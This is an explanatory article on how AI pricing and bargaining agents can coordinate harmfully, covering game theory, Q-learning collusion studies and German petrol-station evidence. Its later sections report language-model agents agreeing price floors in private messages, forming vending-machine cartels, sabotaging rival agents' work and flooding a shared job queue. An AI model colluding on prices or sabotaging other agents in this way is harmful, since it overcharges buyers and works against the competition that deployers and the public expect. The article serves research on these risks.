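# When AI agents coordinate on harmful outcomes: collusive pricing, unfair allocation and the tests for them

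## How successful coordination can do harm

AI agents coordinate when each agent's choices come to fit the others', whether or not anyone planned it. They already set petrol prices, bid for advertising space and bargain for the people who deploy them. Coordination is usually welcome, and much research aims to produce more of it. But a group of agents can also coordinate well and leave others worse off, such as customers who pay more because rival sellers have stopped undercutting one another. Often no agent has malfunctioned. Each does the best it can for its owner given what the others do, and the harm comes from the combination. Game theory explains how such patterns persist. Many of them do not break the law.

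### Agents, games and equilibria

An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program that sets prices. A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions, such as setting a price, based on written instructions and a history of what has happened so far. In game theory, a game is any situation in which one agent's result depends on what the others do. A description of a game lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, a game's outcome may be one that none of the agents intended.

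An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, write the condition as

u_i(a\*) ≥ u_i(a_i′, a\*_−i) for every player i and every alternative a_i′,

where u_i is player i's payoff, a\* is the full set of strategies and a\*_−i is the part of it that belongs to everyone except i. The condition concerns stability only, and a stable outcome can be bad for the players themselves. In an example from the same paper, two parties choose software agents to bargain over a contract. Each can deploy a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and one party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The only equilibrium has two cheap models and the tool, and pays each party 3.90. Two strong models without the tool would pay 3.91 and 4.23. Neither party can get there alone: if the party without the tool switches to the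 strong model by itself, its payoff falls to 2.51.

In a repeated game, the same players meet more than once, and each can base its next move on what happened before. This lets them reward or punish each other for earlier moves, which they cannot do if they meet only once.

A convention is one of several possible equilibria, and a population keeps it because everyone expects others to follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is still the received view according to *Convention for One* (2026). In that account, conventions are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. They are arbitrary because another pattern would also have worked. Most treatments agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, that neither human nature nor the rest of the world determines which convention a group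 must have. Driving on either side of the road keeps people safe, provided that everyone uses the same side.

### Failing to coordinate, fighting and colluding

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three failures by the agents' goals and what people want from the system. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete.

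In their own experiment on miscoordination, they trained one language model to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to yield to the left, as Indian drivers do. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a much larger waste. Its researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with finite bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, so the flood helped hardly anyone inside or outside the group. Anthropic attributes failures of this type to conformity. Copies of one model make similar choices in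 similar circumstances, so if one agent has a bad idea, the others are likely to have it too. The case does not fit neatly into Hammond and colleagues' scheme. They use "miscoordination" only for agents with identical preferences, but here each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, which is closer to conflict over a shared resource.

Conflict is clearer in another of Anthropic's experiments, where three agents were told to port the same program to three different languages and began to sabotage one another's work. Collusion, by contrast, looks like success to the agents taking part. When Anthropic gave rival pricing agents a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic also suggests a shared forum as the remedy for the flooded queue, even though a similar facility helped the pricing agents overcharge.

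This is why making agents more capable won't solve every problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

A small market shows how collusion can hold without a contract or even a conversation. Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them 10 per unit. Each of 100 buyers wants one unit, values it at 20 and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly. Prices are whole numbers. This is an example of Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose prices and buyers respond.

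Suppose the sellers meet only once. If both charge 20, each sells 50 units at a margin of 10 and earns 500, while the buyers pay what the good is worth to them and gain nothing. This is not an equilibrium, because a seller who drops to 19 takes all 100 buyers at a margin of 9 and earns 900. The rival would then do better at 18, and the undercutting continues. At 11, each seller earns 50 and the buyers gain 9 apiece, or 900 in total. A seller who went down to 10 would earn nothing, and one who went up to 12 would lose every customer, so 11 is an equilibrium. With whole-number prices, 10 and 12 are also equilibria, but at either of them a seller could move by 1 without losing money. At 11 any change would lose the seller money, which makes it the natural benchmark. A supracompetitive price is one above the price that rivals would reach in one-shot competition, and in this market 20 is well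 above it.

Now let the sellers meet every week, with no last week in sight. Each follows a simple rule: charge 20 as long as both have always charged 20, and if anyone ever charges less, charge 11 for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a seller puts on next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping to 20 is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ).

Undercutting to 19 is worth 900 now and 50 in every later week:

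900 + 50δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping to 20 is at least as good as undercutting when 500 ≥ 900(1 − δ) + 50δ, which gives δ ≥ 400/850, or about 0.47. A seller that undercuts gains 400 once and then loses 450 a week. The threat of punishment is credible because, once both sellers charge 11, neither gains by changing its price alone.

A weight of 0.47 is easy to reach. A seller at that threshold values money due next week at less than half of what it would be worth today, whereas a firm that changes prices weekly and expects to stay in business will have a weight close to 1. Even a mild threat is enough to keep such a patient seller from undercutting. If both sellers return to 20 after a single week at 11, the undercutter gains 400 and loses 450 a week later, so the high price holds for weights of about 0.89 and above.

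The arrangement is also harder to keep when there are more sellers or when detection is slow. The threshold under the permanent threat rises to about 0.74 with four sellers and about 0.90 with ten, since each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting. If the rival needed two weeks to notice a price cut, the undercutter would collect 900 twice, and two sellers would need a weight of about 0.69.

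Neither seller has sent the other a message. Collusion is tacit when rivals sustain supracompetitive prices without communicating or agreeing, and explicit when they do so through communication or agreement. The same arithmetic applies to both. It shows that a price of 20 would last once both sellers expected it, but not how they might come to expect it.

### Inefficient, unfair, unlawful

Buyers are 900 worse off at a price of 20 than at 11. This is harm in the sense that people outside the arrangement do worse than they would under competition. This loss alone does not show whether the outcome is also inefficient, unfair or unlawful.

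An outcome is inefficient if everyone's combined gains are smaller than they could have been. By this definition, the high price in the example is efficient. At a price of 11, the sellers earn 100 and the buyers gain 900; at 20, the sellers earn 1,000 and the buyers gain nothing. The total is 1,000 in both cases because all 100 buyers still buy, so the higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers.

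Most real demand slopes, which means that some buyers drop out as the price rises. Suppose that 60 of the buyers value the good at 20 and the other 40 at 14. At 11 everyone still buys, and total gains are 760. At 20 the sellers earn 600 between them, and 40 people go without something that is worth 14 to them and costs 10 to make. The missing 160 goes to nobody. The permanent threat of 11 still supports the high price, now for weights of about 0.49 or more. (Where the loss takes the form of higher costs, such as longer journeys, economists often use the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable.)

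Whether a price is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. If the standard is an equal split between the sellers' side and the buyers' side, the right price in the original example is 15, and the competitive price of 11 is also unfair, to the sellers. Efficiency and fairness can also conflict among the agents themselves. In a second example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two parties must each pick a format in which their negotiating agents will talk. If both pick free-form language, their payoffs are 5 and 3. If both pick a structured format, the payoffs are 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each party −2. Both ways of matching are efficient equilibria, but they are unequal. In a third equilibrium, which treats the parties alike, each picks at random, choosing its own favourite with probability 7/12. They then mismatch slightly more than half the time, and each averages less than 1. A mediator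 could do better by tossing a coin and recommending the same format to both. Each party would then average 4 and have no reason to ignore the advice.

Whether the two sellers have broken the law depends on how they arrived at 20. Liability under competition law generally depends on whether there was an agreement, so sellers who settled the price by telephone can be treated very differently in court from sellers who reached it by watching each other, even if the damage is the same. Hammond and colleagues add two complications. Existing legislation may not cover some forms of collusion between AI systems, partly because it is hard to attribute intent to a simple algorithm. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also break down if agents communicate in ways that humans don't. Discrimination law is a separate matter, concerned with which groups bear a burden.

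### Why there are so many equilibria

The sellers in the example could sustain any price p from 12 to 20, not only 20. A seller who undercuts by 1 gains 50(p − 12) once and loses 50(p − 11) in every later week, so the price holds if δ is at least (p − 12)/(2p − 23).

| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each seller | Gain of all buyers | Lowest weight that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50 | 900 | 0 |
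| 13 | 150 | 700 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 250 | 500 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 400 | 200 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 500 | 0 | 0.47 |

Sellers patient enough for the last row are patient enough for all the others. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than it could secure against the most hostile rivals. In the two-seller market that minimum is zero, so an arrangement that brings one seller an average of 900 a week and the other 100 is also possible in equilibrium.

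*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) extends the theorem to language models that each advise a whole population of clients. In this setting, it may be clear that some model has deviated but not which one to punish. The theorem still holds, at least approximately. In one illustration, the models advise planners, burglars and drivers on whether to name an accomplice in return for leniency. When play repeats, the models can sustain an outcome in which they all score zero, even though in a single round any of them could raise its score to 1 by changing its advice to some clients.

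So "the agents will reach an equilibrium" is a weak prediction about a repeated market, because buyers keep 900 in some equilibria and nothing in others.

### Which equilibrium learning reaches

The equilibrium that agents reach by learning from experience depends on where they started, what happened to them and how they learn. Tests of a single agent may give little warning of the result. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) put 24 copies of a language model into a naming game. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a wider population.

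The researchers tried four models from the Llama and Claude families of 2023 and 2024, and with each one the whole group converged on a single letter. Every letter was equally good, yet some won far more often than others. The researchers traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. On their first move, copies of one Llama model chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they leaned towards M, because they reacted differently to equivalent histories. After one sequence of mismatches an agent chose M with probability 0.85, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Asymmetries like this compounded over many interactions and determined which letter the group settled on. The choice of letter harmed no one outside the group, but a test of each agent's first move would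 have missed the group's strong bias.

There is reason to expect pricing to drift in a particular direction. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses a learning rule that works in long rounds. During each round, a player holds a belief about how its rivals behave and plays a near-best response to it. At the end of the round, the player may test the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it but sometimes experiments, with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number between 0 and 1, V is the player's own long-run payoff, and f increases with V. Players with high payoffs therefore seldom experiment. The player with the lowest f(V) experiments most and is the most likely to upset the pattern the group has reached.

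If all players share the same f, and experiments and testing errors are rare, the group therefore spends nearly all its time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest payoff among the players as high as possible. Wang and Wu apply this to repeated Cournot competition, in which sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. Competitive play in every period remains an equilibrium, but if firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately, the learning parameters can be set so that even the least profitable firm earns more than the competitive benchmark in every long-run outcome. With identical firms, joint profit can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. In the two-seller table, the row for 20 meets the same criterion. The buyers' column does not affect this result, because the experiments depend only on the sellers' payoffs.

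The theorem covers only one family of learning rules. These rules require players to have a model of the game, synchronised rounds and, in the repeated market, repeated restarts. The method also scales poorly as memory grows. The theorem proves that learning can favour collusion even when no one aims at joint profit, but it does not establish whether the pricing programs firms use behave this way.

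Simulations with language models suggest that coordination can also do harm outside markets. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents competing for a limited supply of cheap computing time, where two of them could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited. Warnings to behave fairly or not to collude were often insufficient when exploitation still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment enforced the warning. The two-seller market suggests why, since an unenforced instruction to compete does not change the profits from holding the price (500), undercutting (900) or punishment (50).

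## Two learning algorithms that keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs can arrive at high prices by themselves by having two of them compete in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of it, could not send each other messages and had no goal except profit. They nearly always settled on prices well above the competitive level, and later studies have reproduced the result. Economists still disagree about the cause. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, much as the two sellers in the repeated game do. Critics think the programs simply fail to discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

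### The simulated market

Two firms each sell their own version of a product at a unit cost of 1, and both set a price in every period. In the earlier example all buyers went to the cheaper seller. Here buyers also differ in which version they prefer, so a small price cut wins only some of them. Demand follows the logit formula

q_i = e^((a_i − p_i)/μ) / [e^((a_1 − p_1)/μ) + e^((a_2 − p_2)/μ) + e^(a_0/μ)],

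where q_i is the share of buyers who choose firm i, p_i is its price, a_i is the quality of its product (2 for both firms) and a_0 is the appeal of buying nothing (0). The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how much buyers care about the differences between the products. Firm i earns (p_i − 1)q_i.

In one-shot competition, both firms would charge 1.473 and earn about 0.223 each. If they maximised their joint profit, they would charge 1.925 and earn about 0.337 each. The share of people who buy from either firm would fall from 94% to 73%, and these lost sales make the high price inefficient as well as harmful to buyers. Per potential buyer, buyers would lose about 0.39 and the two firms together would gain only 0.23.

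The programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program bases its choice only on the pair of prices the firms charged in the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

### How the programs learn

The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. With 225 situations and 15 prices, each program keeps a table of 3,375 cells. After every period it updates one of them, the cell for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

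new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′,a′)].

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged and Q(s,a) is the old estimate. The profit just earned is π, and s′ is the new situation, made up of the prices both firms have just charged. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the table for s′ over all possible next prices a′. As in the repeated game, δ is the weight on the next period's profit, and Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95. The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in their main experiment, determines how far one experience moves the estimate.

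Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the firm earns 0.30 and the best value in the new situation is 5.20. The new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The rival's interests don't appear in the formula, and its price enters only as part of the situation.

A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never learn about the other prices, so it must sometimes explore by picking a price at random. It does this in period t with probability ε = e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and falls toward 0. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy if it explores enough, but two Q-learners have no such guarantee because each is learning about a rival that keeps changing. The researchers treated learning as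 complete once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Reaching that point typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

### How high the prices went

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used the profit-gain index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

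where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. Values in between need some care. Two sellers choosing at random from the 15 prices would score about 0.5, because most of those prices are above the competitive one. Calvano and colleagues therefore measured the index after exploration had almost ended.

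Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the main experiment, with 1,000 separate sessions, it was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Making one firm's costs much lower than the other's reduced it only to 0.71, while letting a competitor enter and leave at random brought it below 0.60.

The programs coordinated in different ways across sessions. In just over a quarter of sessions, both charged the same constant price. In more than a third, their prices settled into repeating cycles, mostly two periods long.

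Two control experiments suggest that the programs respond to incentives. Punishment works only if sellers remember past prices and care about future profit. When the programs had no memory, the index stayed close to the roughly 0.12 that the coarse price grid alone could produce. Lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues then tested what would happen if one of the trained programs deviated from the prices the pair had settled on. For one period, they overrode one program and made it charge the price that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the overridden program returned to its own in the next period.

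When a pair of programs has settled at 1.78, each firm earns about 0.32. If one firm cuts its price to around 1.60, its profit rises to about 0.35 for one period. The rival then drops to roughly 1.54, and the firm that cut first ends up just above that. If both charge 1.54 for one period, each earns about 0.25, so the first firm loses 0.07, more than twice what it gained. Prices then climb back, and in most cases the episode is over within five to seven periods. Across the experiment, more than 95% of these cuts lost money for the program that made them.

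Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, and Calvano and colleagues argued that their programs had learned such a scheme. When one program cut its price, the price war that followed made the cut unprofitable. After a small cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period, which is hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a stable level. The rival's response was also harsher in the settings where profits were higher (a correlation of 0.76). Since the programs never communicated, this would be tacit collusion.

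### High prices without punishment

Programs that cannot punish anyone can also end up with high prices. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026), two sellers repeatedly choose between a high and a low price. Each records only its own choices and profits, and has no information about its rival's price or even that a rival exists. Each earns h if both choose high and l if both choose low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1 and the other earns 0, where 1 > h > l > 0. In any single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does.

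Now let h be 0.5 and l be 0.25, and suppose that in 12 rounds both sellers chose high five times, both chose low five times, and each undercut the other once. A seller's average from the high price is (5 × 0.5 + 0)/6, or 0.42. Its average from the low price is (5 × 0.25 + 1)/6, or 0.38. The high price looks better because the sellers happened to move together, so each mostly compares "both high" with "both low". In general the high price looks better to a seller when

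h · x_H + (1 − l) · x_L > 1,

where x_H is the share of its high-price rounds in which the rival also chose high, and x_L is the matching share for low. Douglas and colleagues call this matching synchronicity. They prove that a standard learner with a fixed chance of trying a random price never settles on the high price in the long run. Learners whose experiments fade sometimes do. Two identical learners with no randomness at all always do, since they make the same choices in the same order.

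Programs can also come to charge high prices together when each experiments independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse Q-learners without memory and call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. While both sellers charge high prices, each one's estimate for the high price reflects a cooperative rival. An occasional experiment with the low price pays well, and eventually one seller switches to it. The other soon follows, profits fall, and both sellers' estimates for the low price fall too. Their estimates for the high price hardly change because they now seldom use it, so those estimates still reflect a cooperative rival. Before long the high price has the higher estimate again, and both return to it. The cycle depends on updating the estimates for rarely used prices too slowly, and it disappears if a program updates every price's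 estimate at the same speed.

This is collusion by mistake, in the sense that each seller is passing up profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that Q-learners with limited exploration can keep prices high and stable whether or not those prices are an equilibrium. Conversely, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports that Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough.

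### Telling punishment from failed learning

Calvano and his co-authors accept that both genuine and spurious collusion happen. In their reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), they call high prices genuine collusion if the threat of retaliation supports them and spurious if the programs are missing a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2.

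With random exploration, programs without memory almost always fell to 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The other method, optimistic initialisation, starts every estimate far too high. Each price the program tries then earns less than estimated, so the program moves on to another until its estimates match its profits. Under this method, prices stayed well above cost even when the programs had no memory. Prices also stayed high when the programs had memory but placed almost no weight on the future, so the threat of punishment cannot have been the reason. With random exploration, high prices appeared only as the programs placed more weight on the future. This supports the punishment explanation for the original experiment, which used random exploration.

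A stricter test is whether any deviation would be profitable, including plans that run over many periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the original market, froze their strategies and calculated the best reply to each one. A one-period price cut again set off a price war and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best plan would have raised the deviator's profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained. These results suggest that the learned response deters the one-period cut that Calvano and colleagues tested, but not more profitable deviations.

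This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which found that about half of its sessions ended in an equilibrium and that the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, which they describe as small one-step losses. They also trained their programs differently, for a fixed two million periods with a restart from random prices every 10,000.

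They also question whether the price war is a punishment. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then returned to normal as before. In nine pairs out of ten, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any of the 225 situations, so the recovery after a cut is weak evidence of a strategy for punishing cuts. Calvano and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this point, arguing that a punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the expected price, including an increase. They agree, however, that it is puzzling for programs to learn this by trial and error.

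Changing partners gives less decisive evidence, because even a genuine punishment strategy could fail with a new partner. A seller that has learned to punish any price other than 1.78 will start a price war with a partner that has learned to charge 1.85. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from different training runs, the sellers' average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. They take this to mean that the programs have no collusive strategy of their own, but coordination of either type may work only within the pair that formed it. In the original study, programs that kept learning after a change of partner recovered much of their profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

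Punishment therefore doesn't fully explain the high prices. Learned reactions make the most obvious price cut unprofitable, but prices seem to stay high partly because both programs have stopped exploring for a better plan. Buyers pay too much either way, but the cause affects which remedies would work. A rule against reacting to rivals' prices would prevent punishment, but it would not affect the sellers in *The Illusion of Collusion*, which never see a rival's price.

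### Faster learners and sellers that ignore their rivals

Q-learning is too slow to explain much in a real market. If firms changed prices hourly, a million periods would take more than a century. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same simulated market. Soft actor-critic replaces Q-learning's table with neural networks, so one observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. It explores more where its estimates are uncertain, and it can charge any price in the range.

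Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. The average profit gain was about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. Two sellers setting random prices would gain more than that average, so it is not evidence of coordination by itself. Frick therefore repeated the forced price cut. In 36% of tests the cut was unprofitable, and the rival punished it before prices gradually recovered. The other cuts were profitable, but usually by only hundredths of a percent. The share of unprofitable cuts was also no higher than after 10,000 periods (41%), when prices were still close to competitive. The results show that programs can learn to punish price cuts much faster than Q-learning suggests, but not that they do so reliably. Another modern method Frick tried passed a profit gain of 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival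 did, which looks like failed learning.

Whether high prices appear can depend on the learning algorithm. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), Q-learning reached collusive prices with a small table, while another common learning rule using the same table did not. Bichler and colleagues tested several simple algorithms that learn only from the profit on the price they charged. Most converged to competitive prices. The main exceptions were Q-learning and UCB, a family of algorithms that favour prices they have tried less often. Even these led to higher prices only when a small number of sellers all used the same version. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive.

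Firms might still be tempted to choose software that makes such mistakes. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies that choice in a market where demand is noisy and falls linearly as a seller's price rises. An informed seller estimates how its sales depend on its own price and its rivals' prices, while an oblivious seller estimates only the effect of its own price. If rivals tend to raise prices at the same time, the oblivious seller loses few customers when it raises its own, so it underestimates how sensitive buyers are to its price. Both types re-estimate demand every period and charge the price that would maximise immediate revenue, with a small random change to keep learning.

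When every seller is oblivious and the random changes shrink over time, prices can settle almost anywhere. In three simulated runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and the third in between. But a seller that experiments more than the others learns more and earns more. This gives every seller a reason to keep experimenting, and prices then converge to the competitive level. Sellers gain even more by switching to the informed model. Informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones in a mixed market, and the only stable outcome is that all sellers are informed and prices are competitive.

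Wu and Zeevi's result suggests that one form of failed learning is fragile, because firms that notice the error can profit by correcting it. The result is not evidence against learned punishment, because their sellers consider only immediate revenue, so they have no use for threats.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no list of which stations had adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from structural breaks, meaning dates on which markers of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price, shifted abruptly. Most breaks fell around the time the software became widely available.

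Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that also affect its margin (the gap between its price and its costs). Assad and colleagues therefore used headquarters-level adoption to predict each station's adoption, since a company-wide decision is less likely to depend on conditions around one station.

Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with a local competitor. If the software had only forecast demand better or cut waste, stations without local competitors should have benefited too. An earlier version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) reported that in areas with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. Frick puts the increase at almost a third when nearby competitors adopted and reports no significant change for a station that adopted alone. In *Algorithmic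 Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, conclude that the software "may have softened competition".

Higher margins harm drivers, and the comparison between one adopter and two suggests that the stations interacted, but it does not show how. Margins rose gradually over about two years, which would fit programs that learn from experience, but this was much faster than Q-learning and also faster than Frick's simulations. The researchers could not observe how the software worked. The stations' programs may have learned to punish price cuts, coordinated by mistake, or followed fixed rules for matching a neighbour's price. Clark and Ershov also raise the possibility that competitors' prices become linked because they buy software from the same supplier.

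Calvano and colleagues note in their 2023 reply that field studies like this one typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. Researchers can force a simulated seller to cut its price and freeze its strategy to calculate the best response, but Assad and colleagues had only the prices that stations chose to charge. Their study supports a finding of harm but contains no evidence of an agreement between stations, so it does not show that anyone broke the law.

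## Language models as rival sellers

A large language model can set prices without the hundreds of thousands of periods of market practice that Q-learning programs need before their prices settle. Its training text has already given it a general knowledge of business, and a seller can instruct it in a paragraph. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that two such agents reach supracompetitive prices within 300 periods, even though they are not told to and cannot communicate with each other. Later experiments found the same pattern with newer models, but it weakened or disappeared in some markets, depending on which models competed, the information available to them and their instructions.

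### Two copies of GPT-4 in one market

Fish and colleagues used the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price. Every period, each agent received its instructions, its unit cost, a price ceiling and a table of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, each agent also wrote down plans and insights to read in the next period. Neither agent was told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program.

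The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first, here called the profit prompt, also included the instruction that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the line "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

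Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs with each prompt, prices were usually well above the competitive level. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit-gain index of about 0.55. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to joint profits close to the maximum. The extra fact in the undercutting prompt does not explain the difference, because agents with the profit prompt answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

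A third prompt told the agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later. In the repeated game, impatience makes undercutting more attractive, so prices should have fallen. They averaged 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. In February 2026 the researchers ran the profit prompt again with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the profit-gain index had a mean of about 0.43 and a median of 0.60.

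As with the Q-learning programs, the high prices are harmful and inefficient, and they arise without communication. A merchant could cause them while acting in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

### Fear of a price war

The agents' written plans are a clue to why they keep prices up. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, 221 of them closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these 221 came from the profit prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human managers. They reset a run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and let it choose its price again.

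Sentences expressing concern about price wars raised the price by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers deleted the insights in both experiments, so the deletion cannot explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other. Written concern about price wars therefore pushes prices up, but the effect is modest and few plans mention price wars.

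The agents' actual retaliation was weak. With the profit prompt, when one firm's price was 0.10 lower, its rival's price in the next period was about 0.01 lower, and the effect then faded. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, and the response was larger where prices were higher. But it looks too weak to deter price cuts. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and there are 100 potential buyers. A firm that drops to 1.70 for one period gains about 2.8, then loses about 1.1 if its rival responds as strongly as measured under the profit prompt. These averages could hide a few harsh responses, but the agents seem to have often passed up profitable price cuts, as many of the Q-learners did.

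### Sellers that can send messages

Anthropic studied agents that could also talk to one another. In its pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same good at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

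Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The first is explicit collusion, since the agents agreed on the price floors in writing. The second is harder to judge, because Anthropic does not report how high the prices were. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because two sellers of an identical good also charge the same price when they compete as hard as they can.

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, has seen cartels form in a more complicated setting. In its Vending-Bench test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. In a version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism, an online magazine, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel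 there and that the price of bottled water rose to $3.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though these are small samples. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of them were about coordination, so email volume explains only part of the difference. Newer models did not always collude more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in cartels less than its predecessors.

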